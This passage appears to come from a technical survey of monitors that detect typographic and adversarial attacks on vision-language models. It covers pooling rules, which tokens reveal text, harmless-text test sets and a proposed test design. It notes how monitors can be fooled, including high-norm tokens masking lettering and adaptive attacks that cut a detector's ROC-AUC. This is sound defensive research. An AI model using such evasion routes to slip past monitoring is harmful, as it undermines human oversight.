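| Maximum | 5 | 0.2 | 5 |
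| Highest average in a 3 × 3 window | 3.3 | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| Softmax, temperature 1 | 3.9 | 0.2 | 1.8 |

The mean ranks the faint perturbation above the word. The maximum ranks the word far above the perturbation, but it cannot distinguish the word from one stray reading. The sliding window can tell them apart, but its shape matters, because a word one patch high and six wide would score only 1.7 in a square window.

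The perturbation gives a reading of 0.2 under every rule, but it is easier to detect under some rules than others because readings also vary on clean images. Suppose the readings on clean images are independent across patches and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A linear probe could behave like this, while a dictionary feature would be zero on most patches. Averaging 256 readings reduces the standard deviation to 1/16, so a rise of 0.2 in the mean stands out. The maximum of 256 readings is typically about 2.8 on a clean image, and a rise to 3.0 is hard to distinguish from normal variation. With thresholds that give 2% false alarms, the mean would detect the perturbation 87% of the time and the word 43% of the time. The maximum would detect the word almost every time but the perturbation only about 4% of the time.

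The maximum also gives every patch a chance to cause a false alarm. If a clean patch exceeds the threshold once in 10,000 times and the patches are independent, the false-alarm rate per image is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{256}\approx 2.5\%.$$

Neighbouring patches usually resemble each other, so stray readings would tend to occur together, and fewer clean images would trigger an alarm than if the readings were independent. Monitoring many features raises the number of false alarms again. With 256 features, each image has 65,536 readings, and at the same rate of stray readings, more than 99% of clean images would trigger an alarm if the readings were independent.

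A monitor can avoid the independence assumption by recording the maximum on each of many clean images and setting the threshold from those maxima. This requires more than 100 images, because with only 100, a threshold set for a 2% false-alarm rate depends on the two or three highest maxima, and the true rate could easily be 0.5% or 5%.

Running both rules is a reasonable solution. If each has a 1% false-alarm rate, together they flag at most 2% of clean images. In the bell-curve example, they would detect the perturbation 81% of the time and still detect the word almost every time.

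In experiments on language models, the best way to combine tokens varied. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) reports that the maximum beat the mean in all 12 combinations of model and dataset for detecting hallucinations, or invented answers. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) found the maximum best on two of three tasks and the last token alone best on the third. The last token can gather information from everything before it, much as a class token gathers information from patches. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), the last token gave a ROC-AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.88 for the maximum and 0.85 for the mean.

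How researchers train a detector may explain part of the disagreement. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted directions to the last token, then applied them to every token and took the highest score. In every comparison, this did worse than scoring only the last token, but the study did not fit new directions to all the tokens. A monitor that takes the maximum over patches should therefore use a direction fitted to patches, because one fitted to class tokens may not work on them.

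The mean can also detect a local attack once the attack has spread. Horiba and colleagues trained a linear probe on the average token in the language-model part of their robot system. It detected the adversarial patch in 82% to 85% of cases, with false alarms in 0.4% to 0.7%. Attention had many chances to spread the patch's influence to other tokens before that layer. The researchers left unseen attacks to future work.

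### What each kind of token can show

Patch tokens are the best place to find written text, because most patch features fire near the image content they detect. But patch tokens cannot show whether the text affects the model's answer. A shop sign in the background may activate the same lettering features as a misleading note, even if the sign has no effect on the answer.

In CLIP, a word in the image can affect the label only by reaching the class token through attention, and Gu and colleagues describe class-token features as contributing more directly to a model's behaviour than patch features do. Finding the word in the class token doesn't prove that it changed the label. The probes of Hufe and colleagues found the word there almost every time, even though the models still labelled many of the attacked photographs correctly. A monitor could test whether the word had an effect by suppressing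 the attention heads that carry text and checking whether the label changes.

A monitor for the class token should probably have its own dictionary, since one trained on both class and patch tokens learns mostly from patches. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on class tokens alone, then trained classifiers on the features, in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*. For DINOv2, this raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 83.2% to 83.8%, and on a set of unusually difficult ones from 58.2% to 61.8%. But accuracy on paintings, cartoons and other artistic renditions fell from 75.2% to 66.3%. The dictionary keeps most of the information needed to recognise objects in photographs, but it may describe unusual images poorly, and a monitor is likely to receive them.

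*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* explains that many vision-language models have no trained class token. A monitor for such a model has to look for an image manipulation's effect on the answer in a later component, such as the language model.

Registers are a natural place to look for changes to the whole image, such as blur or altered lighting, because Fel and colleagues found features for these properties there. *Leveraging Registers in Vision Transformers for Robust Adaptation* (2025) found that combining the class token with the average of the registers made a classifier better at rejecting anomalous images. Those images were unfamiliar rather than attacked, so the result does not show that registers reveal adversarial perturbations. Registers also can't reliably locate a change, since *YARD* (2026) describes them as keeping coarse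 information about the whole image but having no stable correspondence to patches. A change in a register may not affect the model's answer either, since the DINO models classified images almost as well when given another image's registers.

High-norm tokens may hold similar information, but their position on the patch grid is misleading. Jiang and colleagues moved these tokens onto the attacked region of an image, where the tokens masked the local content, and report that this improved robustness to typographic attacks by 43%. The same masking could hide text from a monitor, because a high-norm token that falls on a patch with lettering may remove the lettering features there while the word remains visible in the image. A monitor should therefore treat high-norm tokens separately and never use their position to locate a change.

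### Where the alarm should point

Features such as "Despair" fire on patches away from their evidence, so an alarm should report the effective receptive field as well as the patch where the feature fired. For a class-token feature, the effective receptive field is the only location available.

Someone reviewing an alarm can use both the location where the feature fires and the location of its evidence. If a lettering feature fires on a road sign and the evidence is the same sign, the reviewer can read the sign. If it fires on empty sky and the evidence is a small label in a corner, the reviewer should look at the label. When the evidence is spread thinly across the whole image, a perturbation is more plausible than a written word, although a lighting feature would produce a similar map.

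Han and colleagues note that each map requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, so mapping every feature on every image takes a lot of computation. A monitor could map only flagged images, and only the few features that contributed most to the alarm. If a masking test fails to confirm a map, the alarm should mark the location as uncertain.

A feature that has switched off needs different treatment because it has no activation to trace back. The monitor could compare the image with an earlier frame from the same camera, if there is one, and trace the feature in that frame.

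### Harmless text

A monitor that uses lettering features like those of Liu and colleagues could detect almost every typographic attack and still be of little use, because it would also flag book covers, street signs and cereal boxes.

This problem can go unnoticed in testing. Suppose a monitor flags 95% of all images with visible text and no others. On a test set of 100 photographs without text and 100 with misleading words, it detects 95% of the attacks with no false alarms. If a fifth of the ordinary photographs it later receives contain text, it wrongly flags 19% of all the ordinary photographs.

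The clean half of a test set should contain plenty of harmless text. Some of it should be unrelated to the question, such as a brand name on a mug, and some should be correct, such as a note reading "clock" beside a clock. Correct notes are especially useful because they can look almost identical to an attack. For each picture, the researcher can ask the model the same question with the text visible and with it covered, and count the text as harmful only if the model is right when it is covered and wrong when it is visible. By this rule, a misleading note that the model ignored is not a successful attack, and alarms on it should be counted separately.

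### A proposed test

Physiologists learn what a cell responds to by changing one property of a stimulus at a time. A similar test could show which tokens reveal written text and how visible the text must be. No study seems to have carried out the design proposed below.

The researcher starts with 1,000 photographs that contain no text and adds one of four things to each: a misleading class name, the correct class name, a neutral word, or a meaningless shape. The shapes consist of the same letter strokes in scrambled positions, so they match the words in area, colour and contrast. The researcher also varies three properties of the insertion:

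- its size, from letters half a patch high to letters four patches high;
- its position, including shifts of less than a patch, because these change how the grid cuts the letters;
- its contrast, from barely visible to black on white, with white on black as well.

Four sizes, nine positions and five contrasts for each of the four insertions give 720 versions of every photograph. Testing all of them would take 720,000 images. Drawing 20 random versions of each photograph takes only 20,000 and still leaves about 4,000 images at each contrast. Averaging over the other properties isolates the effect of contrast, just as reverse correlation isolates the effect of one pixel by averaging over the rest.

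For each image, the researcher records the monitor's reading separately for the patches under the insertion, the other patches, the class token, the registers and the high-norm tokens. If the model has a distinct group of high-norm tokens, the researcher can select the 2% of tokens with the largest norms, as Baxevanakis and colleagues do. The researcher sets a separate threshold for each kind of token, so that each gives false alarms on 2% of several thousand ordinary photographs, many of which contain harmless text.

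The main result would be a plot of detection rate against contrast, with a curve for each kind of token. Another curve would show how often the inserted word changes the model's answer. Suppose the word changes half of the answers at 30% contrast, and a monitor that reads the patch tokens detects half of the words at 10%. That monitor usually detects a word at a lower contrast than the word needs to change the answer. If a monitor that reads the class token reaches 50% detection only at 40% contrast, it misses many successful attacks.

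A patch feature that fires equally on words and scrambled shapes detects marks that look like writing. A class-token feature that fires on the misleading word but not on the shapes is more likely to reflect what the word means. Comparing the misleading word with the correct one shows whether the monitor responds to the conflict between text and picture or to any readable class name.

The test should also vary sharpness. İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, overlaid a sharply outlined phrase and a softly shaded one and asked six recent commercial models to read both. In images 512 pixels wide, people read the soft phrase 96% of the time, but none of the models got it completely right more than 1% of the time. When the images were shrunk to 64 pixels, the sharp phrase became unreadable and the models read the soft one 94% to 100% of the time. The study did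 not vary contrast. Its results suggest that a monitor should receive the image at the same resolution as the model it protects, since resizing can change which words are readable.

The same design would work for adversarial perturbations. Perturbation strength would replace contrast, the size of the perturbed area would replace letter size, and random noise of equal strength would replace the scrambled shapes.

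### Attackers who adapt

All these tests use fixed attacks, computed without regard to the monitor. A monitor that does well on them may fail against an attack that adapts to keep the monitor's readings normal.

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes a detector that compares CLIP's final image vector with 70 general descriptions of animals, vehicles, food and other things. A small classifier then receives 43 numbers summarising the pattern of similarities and how much it changes when the image is slightly shifted or blurred. On a collection of small images, the detector reached a ROC-AUC of about 0.99 or higher against three kinds of fixed attack. When the attacks were also designed to evade the detector, the scores fell to between 0.77 and 0.82. The two experiments used slightly different set-ups, so adaptation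 may not explain the whole drop. Four simpler detectors did worse under the adaptive attacks, averaging between 0.66 and 0.69.

The published detection rates for SAEgis come only from fixed attacks. Its threshold limits false alarms on clean images similar to those used to set it, but does not guarantee any particular detection rate. Anyone planning to rely on such a monitor should ask for detection rates under both fixed and adaptive attacks, measured at the same false-alarm rate.
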